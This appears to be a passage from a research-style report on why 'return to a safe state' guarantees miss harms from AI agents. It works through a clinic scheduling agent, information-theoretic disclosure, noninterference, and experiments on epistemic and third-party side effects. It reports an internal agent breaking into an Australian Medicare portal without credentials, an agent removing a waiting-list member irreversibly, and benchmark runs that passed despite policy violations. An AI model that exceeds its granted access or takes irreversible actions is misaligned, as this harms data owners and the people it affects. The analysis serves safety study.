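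One remedy was to use feedback to teach the agent a penalty for side effects. The agent still put the task first, and could take a slower route only within a fixed allowance, which Saisubramanian and colleagues call *slack*. To find the smallest slack that was enough to avoid the harmful actions, they solved the task with and without those actions and took the difference in cost. This slack was typically within 15% of the cost of the task.

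The tests used five 15-by-15 grids for box pushing and five for a driving task, in which a car going fast through a puddle could splash pedestrians. A severe side effect carried a penalty of 10 and a mild one 5. An oracle standing in for a person gave the feedback, with budgets of up to 7,000 queries. The agent needed the fewest examples when the oracle corrected its actions as it went. When the oracle instead judged randomly chosen actions, either by stating the exact penalty or by rejecting every harmful action, 500 answers reduced side effects considerably. Demonstrations of the whole task worked less reliably, partly because the agent learned nothing about places the demonstrator had not visited.

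In those experiments, the agent's state included the type of surface under the box. Saisubramanian and colleagues then removed the surface type, as a designer thinking only about the task might, and the agent learned less well. Pushing the box across bare floor and across the rug were now the same action in the same model state, so the agent got conflicting feedback about it. If one push in five crosses the rug, at a penalty of 5, the best single estimate is a penalty of 1 for every push, which gives the agent no reason to go around the rug. More feedback can't correct this, for the reason given in the proof.

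The other remedy, *environment shaping*, changes the room and leaves the agent's model as it is. A person looks at some of the agent's planned routes, picks the change that reduces harm the most after subtracting its cost, and keeps it if the agent can still do its job. In the box-pushing test, dirtying a rug or knocking over a vase carried a penalty of 5, and the robot's state did not include the surface. The 24 possible changes included covering the rug with a protective sheet. After seeing at most five routes, the simulated person found a change that prevented the side effects without altering the robot's route. Evaluating at most three changes worked about as well as considering all 24. Learning from 500 pieces of feedback failed in the same setting.

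Shaping removed side effects less completely in a driving test with potholes, where the car could accept up to 25% more cost. Considering every change eliminated the side effects after ten observed routes, but some remained with a limit of four changes.

A protective sheet works by making the displayed condition true. The robot's model still does not distinguish rug from floor, but pushing a box over either one now does no harm. The clinic could similarly switch off public links in its file service. Strangers could then not open a patient list through one, so the model state would not be leaving out that risk. Both remedies, however, require the person who shapes the environment to already know about the hazard that the agent's model omits. Saisubramanian and colleagues also restricted their study to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, that always follow from the same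 action, and that appear at once. Such effects are much easier to learn about than a copied patient list.

### Harm on the way back

A guarantee that covers only the state in which an excursion ends would miss some harms, even if its model recorded every detail of the world. Suppose the clinic's agent moves a patient's appointment from ten o'clock to three and moves it back after lunch. The calendar again shows ten o'clock, but the patient has spent five more hours in pain and lost an afternoon's pay, and her insurer's noon deadline for a referral has passed. By the next day the pain may have left no trace in her body, but she still suffered it. Whether she met the deadline depends on when the entry was changed back, and the restored entry does not show that time.

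A customer-service agent can leave the database in the correct state and still have misinformed the customer. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated airline and retail customers and pass if they meet criteria such as a correct final database. Depending on the model and the task, between 27% and 78% of the passing runs contained a violation, such as misstating the refund policy or inventing a price. When runs with violations no longer counted as successes, GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks fell from 79% to 58%, and Mistral-Large-3's fell from 68% to 16%.

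GPT-5 also served as the judge, including of its own runs. In manual checks of 131 airline cases, 94 to 95% of the violations it had found were genuine. But many violations harm nobody. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that had earned perfect scores on a related benchmark, and found at least one violation in 48 of them. One frequent type was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which broke the protocol but may not have affected the customer. Both sets of figures are therefore upper estimates of harm, and are stronger evidence that checking the outcome misses events along the way.

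The designer can include irreversible harms by adding a running total of harm to the model state and setting a limit on it. The state could instead record the full history, but *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that including memory in every state keeps the mathematics of an MDP but requires an "extravagant" number of states. For 40 excursions a day, each with one yes-or-no entry for harm, there are $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) possible records, compared with only 41 possible totals.

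A total is accurate only if harms add up. One missed dose of a medicine may do nothing, while three in a row put the patient in hospital, and a count of three does not show whether the missed doses were consecutive. The feedback method in the rug experiments has the same limitation, since it penalizes each action separately. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) instead attaches side effects to whole sequences of actions. The system learns a *finite state controller*, a small machine with a fixed number of memory states, that predicts the severity of a sequence's side effects. The agent then uses this prediction as a constraint when it plans. Four memory states would be enough for the missed doses: one each for a current run of zero, one or two misses, and one for having reached three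 in a row.

### A permanent record of disclosure

Suppose the clinic's designer adds a flag, $D$, to the model state. It starts at 0 and changes to 1 as soon as anyone outside the clinic can open a patient list. $D$ never goes back to 0, because the agent cannot undo the disclosure. A day with a public link and a day without one now end in different model states.

The flag has to survive the restore. If the manager's saved copy includes $D = 0$ and the return policy writes that copy back, the restore erases the record. Abrich found a similar fault in WorkArena, a benchmark of browser-based office tasks for agents. A script on the page sets a flag when the agent changes a form field it was not asked to change, but submitting the form loads a new page and usually clears the flag. When the verifier ran only once, after submission, it passed all 36 valid test runs with an unrequested change.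 In a further test, a copy of the verifier that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 altered runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

With a lasting flag, the designer has to decide whether states with $D = 1$ belong in the safe set. If they do not, an agent that has shared a list can never return to the safe set, and its probability of return is zero. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent shares a list during an excursion and $r$ the probability that it can restore the configuration if it does not. The probability of return is then

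$$(1-p)\,r .$$

When δ and $r$ are both 0.99, $p$ must be zero, so the guarantee forbids sharing altogether. If the supplier improves $r$ to 0.999 and δ stays at 0.99, the agent may share a list in up to 0.9% of excursions. A designer who wants to rule out sharing entirely should forbid it with a separate rule, because a leaked list and a rejected calendar entry count as the same kind of failure under δ.

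The designer can instead relabel the flagged states as safe, so that every configuration in the old safe set is safe with either value of $D$. Whether a state is safe then depends only on the calendar, the permissions and the queue, so the guarantee is no stronger than it was without the flag. The manager can still use the record to warn patients.

Dai suggests a way to decide which irreversible changes to accept. He calls an MDP recoverable if the best achievable long-run average reward is the same from every state, even if the agent can never revisit some of them. Mixing cream into coffee is irreversible, but most people who do it want the mixture, whereas a broken glass is a loss to someone who has only glue to repair it. Under this test, the designer would relabel a flagged state as safe if the agent could do as well from there as before.

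The test works poorly for disclosure. The clinic's agent earns its reward for scheduling, and it can schedule just as well after a leak. Penalizing the leak would not change the result, because a single penalty of any size averages to zero over an unlimited future.

One defence of the flag is that it makes the guarantee correct. The clinic cannot recover from a disclosure, so a promise of recovery should exclude actions that cause one, and an agent that refuses to create a public link is doing what the manager wants. This is a good defence when the forbidden action is rarely useful, but it weakens as the flag excludes more useful actions. Suppose 30 of the agent's 40 daily excursions end with a notice to a patient about a new appointment time. A notice, like a public link, gives someone information that the clinic cannot take back. If the designer extends the flag to every irreversible disclosure,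 the agent can no longer make those 30 excursions, or any in which a stand-in doctor reads a file.

A permanent flag can also disable the guarantee, because after one leak $D$ stays at 1 and no later excursion can end in the safe set, however careful the agent is. The designer could have the flag record only disclosures since the morning's check, which treats yesterday's leak as part of today's starting point. The guarantee would then apply to new leaks, but at 0.9% per excursion and 40 excursions a day, it would still permit one about every three days.

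The designer could restrict the agent less by setting the flag only when someone other than the patient and the staff treating them can open a file or read a message. The agent could then send its 30 notices but would still have to avoid public links. The designer would have to specify in advance who may learn what. If the patient shares a phone with a relative, a notice on that phone would set the flag only if the model state records who else uses it.

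## Checking for disclosed information and changed beliefs

Once a stranger has read the clinic's patient list, removing the public link does not restore the stranger's ignorance.

### What an outsider keeps

Information theory measures a gain in knowledge in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose an outsider knows that a certain patient attends the clinic and thinks 50 diagnoses equally likely. On learning the right one, the outsider gains

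$$\log_2 50 \approx 5.6 \text{ bits}.$$

Closing the link does not change the outsider's probabilities, which are 1 for the right diagnosis and 0 for the other 49. To undo the disclosure, the clinic would have to return each of the 50 probabilities to 1/50. People do forget things and lose files, but the clinic cannot make this happen or check that it has.

If a cold and HIV are equally likely, learning of either gives the outsider the same 5.6 bits, so bits do not measure harm. They are more useful for adding up partial disclosures. Suppose one excursion reveals which specialist the patient sees, which leaves 10 possible diagnoses. Another reveals how often she comes in, which leaves two, and a third reveals the name of a drug, which leaves one. The outsider gains about 2.3, 2.3 and 1 bits. Pressing "restore" after each excursion does not put any diagnoses back on the outsider's list, so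 these gains add up. A limit of 2.5 bits per excursion would therefore allow all three, although together they disclose the diagnosis.

### Actions that only read

The public link appeared in the folder permissions for ten minutes, but an agent can also disclose information without changing the model state at all. Suppose the clinic's agent needs to know how much time to book for a patient's first chemotherapy session, and types her name, age and type of cancer into a search engine. The search sends these details to the search company's server, which can store them. The calendar and the permissions stay the same, and the request never enters the outgoing-message queue, which holds only mail.

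Querying a database that somebody else runs also discloses information. If the agent asks an insurer's system whether a named patient's policy covers a certain drug, the insurer learns that the clinic is considering the drug, whatever the answer.

Even a request without personal details can disclose private information. If a health website has one page for each of 50 diagnoses, the agent's choice of page reveals up to 5.6 bits of information. The site's operator can link that information to a patient if the agent has just asked the same site for directions from her address.

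Read-only access is a weak safeguard against disclosure because it only stops the agent from changing a database. The agent can still send requests anywhere and put any information it has in them.

### The Medicare portal

A 2026 incident in Australia shows that an agent can read files and leave their owner little trace of it. Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance programme Medicare, publishes statistics through an online portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June (still 18 June in the United States),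 it got into the Medicare portal.

OpenAI later described the method in an email to Services Australia. The agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read a small test file. OpenAI mentioned no other change to the server. Services Australia could remove the test file by restoring a backup, but that would not affect OpenAI's records of the run. OpenAI evidently kept such records, since it discovered the access by reviewing past runs.

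The two organisations were slow to share this information. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but the company did not email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the access. The email went to an address for public reports of security flaws, and nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, he criticised OpenAI's delay and promised to investigate why government systems had failed to detect the agent, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

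Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports him explaining that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. Kwon also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had learned to inform people sooner, "even with partial information".

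Accounts of the files differ a little. OpenAI's email mentions program files, settings and one test file. The Straits Times refers to non-public Medicare statistics, and an entry on the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page cites officials who said the agent had read public and non-public files and written files, in the plural, to an internal server. OpenAI reviewed its own agent's actions and found no evidence that it had read patient records, personal information or credentials. The finding about patient records doesn't rest on that review alone, because Defence Minister Richard Marles said the portal held only aggregated figures, with no individual claims or medical histories.

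In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. They include considering mandatory, time-bound reports of AI incidents, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks agent incidents. The government did not release the review's findings, so the public still depends largely on OpenAI's description of what its agent read. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could currently choose whether to notify anyone.

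### Comparing possible runs

Adding every outgoing request to the model state would not be enough to detect disclosure. The record might show that the clinic's agent opened a public page about diabetes, but this reveals something about the patient only if the agent would have opened a different page for a patient with a different illness. We can't check that from the record, because it contains only what the agent did.

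Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer built this comparison into a definition of secrecy in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). Their condition, *noninterference*, divides the users of a system into a group $H$, whose activity is secret, and a group $L$, who must not learn about it. It requires that

$$\text{view}_L(w) = \text{view}_L\big(\text{purge}_H(w)\big) \quad \text{for every sequence of commands } w .$$

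Here $\text{purge}_H$ deletes all of group $H$'s commands from the sequence, and $\text{view}_L$ is what group $L$ sees. The condition requires $L$ to see exactly what it would have seen if $H had done nothing. At the clinic, $H$ could be the doctors who enter diagnoses and $L$ could be everyone outside. The condition fails if deleting a doctor's entry would change any request that the agent sends out.

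The designer cannot replace this comparison with a rule that checks one run (a complete history of the system) at a time. Suppose, for example, that a patient has either diabetes or depression, and an outsider who knows the agent's program can see which page the agent opens.

| Agent's rule | Page opened for diabetes | Page opened for depression | Outsider learns the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
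| Always diabetes | Diabetes | Diabetes | No |
| Always depression | Depression | Depression | No |
| Matching page | Diabetes | Depression | Yes |
| Swapped page | Depression | Diabetes | Yes |

The two agents that always open the same page keep the secret, so a good test should pass both. Together, their runs cover all four combinations of illness and page. A test that judges runs one at a time must therefore accept all four combinations, so it also passes the agent that opens the page matching the illness. That agent leaks the secret because the page it opens changes with the illness, which can only be seen by comparing its runs.

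Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider generalised the point in *Hyperproperties* (2010). They call a requirement a *trace property* if each run meets or breaks it on its own. Staying inside a set of ordinary system states and getting home by a deadline are both trace properties. A *hyperproperty* is a requirement on the whole collection of runs a system could produce. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, and the table shows why no trace property is equivalent to it.

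δ-safety might seem to escape this argument because it averages over many runs. However, it averages scores that each run earns on its own. Suppose the two illnesses are equally likely and both secret-keeping agents average at least δ. The four combinations then have a total score of at least 4δ. The matching and swapped agents divide the same four combinations between them, so at least one of these two leaking agents also averages at least δ. In the clinic's case all four agents get the same score, since opening a web page has no effect on the configuration.

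Noninterference is too strict for most useful software. The clinic's agent has to tell a specialist why a patient is coming. Even a login page that rejects a wrong four-digit PIN reveals that the PIN is one of the other 9,999, which is about 0.00014 bits of information. Designers therefore allow exceptions by listing who may learn what.

### Putting the observer into the state

The designer can return to a test on states by making the state larger. One way is to run two copies of the system side by side, with the same public inputs but different diagnoses, and mark the pair as soon as an outsider would see any difference between them. The system keeps the diagnosis secret if the pair always stays unmarked, so the ordinary tools for safe sets apply. Clarkson and Schneider identify a class of hyperproperties that can be checked by comparing a fixed number of runs. The paired system is much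 larger, since a million states make a trillion pairs. If the agent makes random choices, the copies may differ by chance, so the designer has to compare how likely the outsider is to make each observation under each diagnosis.

Another method tracks what a particular observer could have worked out. Let $K$ be the set of secrets that fit everything the observer has seen. A secret is *opaque* to the observer if every run in which it is true looks the same as some run in which it is false, so $K$ always contains at least one alternative to it. A designer can require more alternatives. In the example with three partial disclosures, $K$ shrank from 50 diagnoses to 10, then two, then one. A rule that $K$ must contain at least 10 would allow the first excursion and forbid the second. If the model state includes $K$, the states that satisfy this rule form an ordinary safe set.

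Both methods restore a state-based test, but a guarantee of return is still not useful when the fact is permanent. If the patient's diagnosis is fixed and the observer forgets nothing, $K$ can shrink but never grow, and the mark on a pair of runs never disappears. As with the disclosure flag, the agent can stay inside the safe set but cannot return once it leaves, so the designer needs a guarantee that it will never leave.

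Either method also depends on knowing who is watching and through which channels. Suppose a map service has narrowed a patient's diagnosis to 10 possibilities and an insurer has narrowed it to 12, and both sets pass the rule. If the two companies share their data, they can rule out every diagnosis that isn't on both lists, which may leave only one. A channel the designer has overlooked, such as the length of each appointment as seen from the waiting room, shrinks the observer's real $K$ but not the $K$ in the model. Services Australia could not have tracked what OpenAI's agent had learned, because it did not know the agent was there. Even with one known observer, 50 diagnoses give $2^{50}$ possible values of $K$, or about a quadrillion, so a designer would usually have to approximate.

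### Passwords and medical histories

$K$ can grow again if the secret changes. When an intruder learns a doctor's password, the clinic can choose a new one at random, and the intruder then knows no more about the current password than before the breach. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) counts a belief as knowledge only if it is true, so a change in the world can alter what people know while their beliefs stay the same. Once the password changes, the intruder's belief about it is out of date and no longer counts as knowledge. The clinic cannot change a diagnosis in this way, because editing the file would not change the patient's medical history.

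A return guarantee can therefore cover replaceable secrets. The designer adds a variable to the model state that records whether the password has leaked since it was last changed, and excludes states with a leaked password from the safe set. The return policy then replaces the password and resets the variable. This protects the account from then on, but the intruder may already have used the old password to read files or tried it on the doctor's other accounts.

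Somebody must also know about the leak. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had read any credentials on the Medicare server, but if the agent had read them, the company would not have warned Services Australia for 83 days. Patients may not know that anyone holds their data. After hackers compromised more than 400,000 documents on a New Zealand patient portal in December 2025, the privacy commissioner found that many patients had not known they had an account there, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Manage My Health breach* (2026).

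Many breaches expose a mixture of secrets, only some of which can be replaced. Cyprus Mail lists several Australian cases. A 2026 breach at the energy company Origin exposed the card and bank account details of around 900,000 customers, and banks can replace those details. A 2022 breach at the phone company Optus exposed passport numbers and home addresses. A government can issue a new passport, but few people will move house because of a leak. In the same year, a breach at the health insurer Medibank compromised personal and health claims data of around 9.7 million current and former customers, whose medical histories cannot be replaced. Other secrets are only useful for a limited time. For example, a burglar may use the time of a patient's appointment to work out when she is out, but this only helps until she gets home.

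### False beliefs, ignorance and harmful truths

Leaked secrets are one kind of *epistemic side effect*, an unintended change to what a person or another agent knows or believes. Klassen and colleagues also count false beliefs and ignorance as epistemic side effects. They point out that the usual reward functions for MDPs depend on the state of the environment and not on beliefs, so an agent has no incentive to leave people well informed.

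An agent can create a false belief by giving wrong information, by doing something that observers misinterpret, or by changing the world while nobody is looking. In the last case, returning to the earlier state soon enough makes the belief true again. For example, if a robot moves the plates to another cupboard and puts them back before anyone wants one, the owner is again right about where they are.

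But a return can also create a false belief. Suppose the clinic's agent moves tomorrow's ten o'clock appointment to three and notifies the patient. That evening the manager presses "restore" to fix an unrelated problem, and the calendar goes back to ten. The patient still believes her appointment is at three, so she will arrive five hours late. The supplier would count this return as a success, even though it caused the harm.

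A person can be left ignorant when, for example, a robot puts their things away in places they do not know about, or an agent changes their password without telling them. Returning the things or restoring the old password solves the problem unless the person needed them in the meantime.

True beliefs can do harm even when nothing private is involved. In an example from Klassen and colleagues, Bob believes that a mall is closed and that it would be safe to visit if it were open. The mall is open, but a pandemic makes it unsafe. His virtual assistant truthfully tells him that it is open, so he goes and gets infected. An assistant that checked only whether its statements were true would have made the same mistake.

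### The kitchen experiments

Klassen and colleagues used a simulated kitchen to test a way to make a robot avoid such effects. The robot cooks a meal, using utensils from a corner cupboard and dishes from a cupboard on the right, and leaves. A human then comes in to do her own task. The robot can see everything, but the human cannot see into closed cupboards and does not see what the robot does. The robot and the human each lose 1 point for every action they take.

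The robot gets its normal reward $r$ for each action. On the last one, it also gets a share of what the human can expect to achieve afterwards:

$$\alpha_1\, r + \gamma\, \alpha_2\, E_V\big[V(h, s)\big].$$

$V(h,s)$ is the human's expected future reward when the kitchen is in state $s$ and she has made the observations $h$. It depends on both because she chooses her actions based on what she has seen, and their effects depend on the actual state of the kitchen. The average $E_V$ accounts for the robot's uncertainty about what she wants and how she will pursue it. In the experiments, the discount factor $\gamma$ and the weight $\alpha_1$ were 1 and $\alpha_2$ was 4.01, so a point lost by the human counted about four times as much as one lost by the robot.

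Klassen and colleagues compared a robot using this method with one that had only its normal reward, and with one that considered the human's future reward but assumed she could see everything. The table gives the extra penalty the human suffered in each case.

| Case | Robot considers what the human can see | Normal reward only | Robot assumes the human sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Human wants the dishes | 0 | −7 | 0 |
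| B. Human wants the utensils | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| C. Human wants the dishes and checks only one cupboard | 0 | −∞ | 0 |
| D. Warning sign on a wet floor | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| E. Expired food in an open cupboard | 0 | −8 | −8 |

Cases A to C concern false beliefs about where things are. The robot with only its normal reward put everything in the corner cupboard because that was quickest. A human who wanted the dishes looked in the wrong place and lost 7 points. In case C she never found them, which Klassen and colleagues score as minus infinity. The robot that assumed she could see everything put it all in the right-hand cupboard, the most convenient place for somebody who knew it was there. Klassen and colleagues' own method returned each item to where the human expected it, and the robot lost 4 points by doing so.

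In case D, the robot's shortest route knocks over a "Wet Floor" sign, so the human has no way of knowing that the floor is wet, and slips. In an earlier workshop paper, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith explain that the robot that assumed the human could see everything also knocked over the sign, because a human who could see the wet floor would not need it. Their method took a detour that lost the robot 2 points. In case E, a true belief harms the human. An open cupboard door shows her that there is food inside but not that it has expired, so she gives up 3 points to eat it and loses 5 more by getting sick. Only their method closed the door.

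These results depend on the choice of weight. In cases A and B, the robot assigns equal probability to the human wanting the dishes or the utensils, so leaving everything in the corner cupboard loses her 3.5 points on average and saves the robot 4. With equal weights, the robot would have had no reason to put the dishes back.

Putting things back also made the method less dependent on an accurate model of the human. In case C, the robot wrongly assumed that the human would check a second cupboard, but she never had to because the dishes were where she expected them. When someone has left an object in a known place, returning it there is a cautious choice even if the robot knows little about that person.

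For their experiments, Klassen and colleagues designed five scenarios to illustrate the method. They wrote the possible human policies by hand and calculated the relevant values from them, so the robot did not have to learn how people form beliefs. In the workshop paper, they suggest that a robot could instead simulate the human by sampling goals she might have and working out how she would pursue them. This assumes that the robot knows what she can observe and that she can take the same kinds of action as the robot. Real people also forget things, hold conflicting beliefs and fail to draw obvious conclusions.

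The method does not represent beliefs directly. It penalises a false belief only if the belief lowers the human's expected reward, so the robot receives no penalty for misleading someone in a way that never affects their task. The method also considers only one human, but a leaked patient list involves at least the patient and the person who reads it. If the robot added up everyone's expected reward, a blackmailer's gain from reading the list would offset part of the patient's loss.

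## Checking for effects on other people and agents

Suppose a robot and a roofer climb a ladder to the same roof. When the robot finishes its work, it climbs down and takes the ladder back to the depot, stranding the roofer. The robot's policy is δ-safe at any safety level because the robot is certain to get home. δ-safety does not depend on whether anyone else still has a way back.

The robot took away something that another person needed. If people change their plans because of a temporary state, an agent can also harm them by reversing that state and disrupting their new arrangements. Both harms can occur even if the agent reveals no secret and leaves no one with a false belief.

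A place in a queue is easy to lose in this way. In a case from *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), an agent removed another member from a waiting list while trying out a booking system's functions. When asked to undo this, it reported that it could not restore the member's place, though the agent itself had lost nothing. The paper classes 42 of 695 cases as having "no effective repair", meaning that the people affected could not undo the action, correct the result or get a meaningful remedy. In some of these cases, the action had removed something needed to undo it.

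### Thirty cancelled appointments

At 10 a.m., the clinic's agent mistakenly cancels 30 of the next day's appointments and emails the patients. At noon the manager notices, restores all 30 appointments to the calendar and tells the patients. But by then three of them have given up their seats on a community minibus, and three others have told their employers that they will work after all. Other passengers have taken the seats and the employers have filled their rotas, so these six patients miss their appointments.

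The system was in the safe set for most of those two hours. The clinic's rules do not exclude missing appointments, so the configuration counted as safe as soon as the mail server sent the cancellations.

The harm depended heavily on how long the cancellation stood. If patients give up their arrangements at a steady rate, and six out of 30 do so in two hours, the expected number after $t$ hours is

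$$30\,\big(1 - 0.8^{\,t/2}\big).$$

This gives about 0.5 patients after ten minutes and almost 15 after six hours. δ-safety treats all of these returns alike.

Some definitions of reversibility leave out the interval altogether. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on agents that have to change course in the middle of a task, calls an action $a$ reversible if it has an inverse $a^{-1}$ such that doing one and then the other leaves the world as it was. That is correct if nobody else acts in between. Let $b$ be the rule by which patients respond to whatever state they find. Without the mistake, the world $w$ would have become $b(w)$. With the mistake and the restore, it becomes

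$$a^{-1}\big(b(a(w))\big),$$

which equals $b(w)$ only if the cancellation made no lasting difference to what the patients did. For someone who did not check her email until the evening, the two are the same. For the six patients they are not. *Revisable by Design* also treats elapsed time as a sunk cost that plays no role in deciding whether to roll back, but the clinic's patients gave up their seats and their leave during that time.

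*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) tested how well changes to an agent that served simulated airline customers could be undone. Restoring the agent's old prompt made it match the original agent as closely as repeated runs of the original matched one another. But none of the methods for undoing a change could reverse its earlier effects on users, such as the answers they had received.

### When the restore does the harm

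During the same two hours, four people on the clinic's waiting list booked freed appointments through its website. One of them then turned down an appointment at another clinic. When the manager presses "restore", all four lose their bookings, and the one who turned down the other appointment is worse off than if the clinic had never offered her a place.

Two of the four had booked times that belonged to patients who could no longer come. The restore takes those two appointments from people who could have used them and gives them to people who cannot. A more careful return would restore 28 appointments and leave the other two with the newcomers. That calendar would have no double bookings, so it would be in the safe set, but it would not match the morning's configuration. The supplier guarantees a return to that configuration, so it would have to count the more careful return as a failure.

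For each of the remaining two times, the original patient and the newcomer both want to come, and the doctor can see only one of them. Whatever the manager does, one of them loses an appointment the clinic had confirmed.

Part of this problem has a technical solution. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which sorts agents' actions by how far someone can reverse them, says that whoever deploys an agent has to supply guards for later writers, among other things. At the clinic, such a guard would check whether anyone else had changed a calendar entry since the agent did and, if so, stop the restore from overwriting it. This would protect the four newcomers until the manager had decided what to do. It would not help the six patients, because they changed a minibus list and their employers' rotas, which the clinic's software can't access.

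### Asking what people could do and what they did

To find such harms, a tester can list every person and agent affected by the excursion from the safe state, compare what each could do before the excursion and after the return, and then check what each did in between.

| Party | Could do at ten o'clock | Did before noon | Can do after the restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 patients | Attend the next day | Nothing that matters here | Attend the next day |
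| Three patients with minibus seats | Attend the next day | Gave up their seats | Attend only if they find other transport |
| Three patients with leave from work | Attend the next day | Agreed to work | Attend only if their employers release them again |
| Three people on the waiting list | Wait for an appointment | Booked a freed time | Wait for an appointment |
| One person on the waiting list | Wait, or accept another clinic's offer | Booked a freed time and declined the offer | Wait for an appointment |

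The before-and-after comparison depends on how well the tester understands what people need. A tester who thinks a patient needs only a calendar entry to attend would find no difference for any of the 30. Asking people what they did in between can reveal variables that the designer left out. Nobody at the clinic had thought of the minibus, but a patient who gave up her seat on it will mention it if asked.

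The "before" column also needs care, because some options expire on their own. If a patient's appointment was at eleven and the restore comes at noon, she can no longer attend it, whatever the agent did. The fair comparison is with what she could have done at noon if the agent had not made the mistake.

The list of affected parties can grow long. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that orders supplies for a company. The order affects the vendor's books, a rival's revenue, the manufacturer's cash and, if the supplies are safety-critical, the risk to workers. None of these parties took part in the decision to let the agent place orders. At the clinic, the list could include the passengers who took the minibus seats and the colleagues whose shifts changed. The tester has to end the list somewhere, and the test leaves out anyone beyond that point,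 just as the robot's guarantee left out the roofer.

### Rewarding an agent for what others can still achieve

Researchers have tried to build the comparison of before and after into the agent itself. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, add a term to the agent's reward for what other people or agents can expect to achieve after it has finished. Three of them later used a similar reward in the kitchen experiments on false beliefs. Both versions weight the agent's own reward by $\alpha_1$ and the added term by $\alpha_2$, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call "caring coefficients". In the earlier version, the added term, $F$, depends only on the state $s'$ in which the agent stops, and not on what others have seen. The agent does not know exactly what others want, so it has a set of possible value functions $V$, each with a probability $P(V)$. The researchers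 consider three choices of $F$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{expected future reward:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_V P(V)\, V(s')\\
\text{worst case:}\quad & \min\nolimits_V V(s')\\
\text{losses only:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_V P(V)\, \min\{V(s'),\, V(s_0)\}
\end{aligned}
$$

With the bottom formula, the agent loses reward if it leaves others worse off than in the initial state $s_0$, but gains nothing by leaving them better off.

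They illustrated the difference with six agents who enter a room from different places and all want to play with the same doll. The agent that goes first has to decide where to leave the doll. If it considers the expected reward, it puts the doll as close as possible to the majority. If it considers the worst case, it minimises the distance for whoever is furthest away. If it counts only losses, it leaves the doll where it found it, because any move would make things worse for one of the others.

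The main experiments took place in a simulated kitchen where one agent prepares a meal and another uses the kitchen afterwards. Each action deducts 1 point. The experiments compared an agent that used the expected-reward formula, one that ignored everybody, and one that considered only what it might itself want to do in the kitchen later. Each pair in the table gives the extra steps for the acting agent, then for the next one.

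| Scenario | Ignores everybody | Considers its own future tasks | Considers the next agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad: an open fridge ruins the food | 0, task impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanuts: the next agent has an allergy | 0, task impossible | 1, task impossible | 2, 0 |
| Salt: the next agent is shorter | 0, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies: the next agent needs a hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

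In the peanut scenario, an agent that considers only its own future tasks wipes the kitchen down, which takes one step. It could then cook there again, but the next agent has an allergy and cannot cook there at all. The considerate agent takes a second step to disinfect the kitchen. In the salt scenario, the tall agent puts the salt on the top shelf for its own use, and the shorter agent needs an extra step to get it down. In the cookie scenario, the agent preheats an oven that it does not need, so the method can produce favours as well as prevent harm.

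Caring more about other agents did not always improve the outcome. In another simulated world, agents make boxes in a factory that has only one key. With $\alpha_2 = 0$, the first agent leaves with the key and the second cannot make anything. With a small positive value, the first agent returns the key on its way out, losing little or no reward. With a large value, it also carries materials to the factory for the second agent, and loses so much reward by doing this that the average reward of the two agents falls.

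Caring about one agent can also harm another. Suppose the shortest path to an exit crosses agent 2's garden, and agent 2 loses 20 points whenever anybody walks through it. An acting agent that gives agent 2 no weight walks through the garden. With a weight of 1, it goes around. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way as well.

All of this depends on knowing what others want and can do. In most of the experiments, the acting agent was certain of the next agent's value function. An agent that wrongly believed nobody had an allergy would stop after wiping the kitchen down. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate distribution over value functions can make the agent fail others or harm them. They also note that the caring coefficients are hard to set because different agents' rewards may be on different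 scales. Another problem they note is that an agent may put off finishing to avoid the penalty for what it has done. They prove that it will finish if there is no discounting, every step gives a negative reward and some policy can finish.

A more serious limitation for the clinic is that the other agents act only after the first one has stopped. If the clinic's agent cancels 30 appointments and restores them before its day ends, the final state and $F$ are both the same as on a day without the mistake. The agent would lose reward for the six patients only if the designer had included minibus seats and leave in the state and modelled how patients respond to a cancellation while the agent is still working.

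### Losing a goal or only a plan

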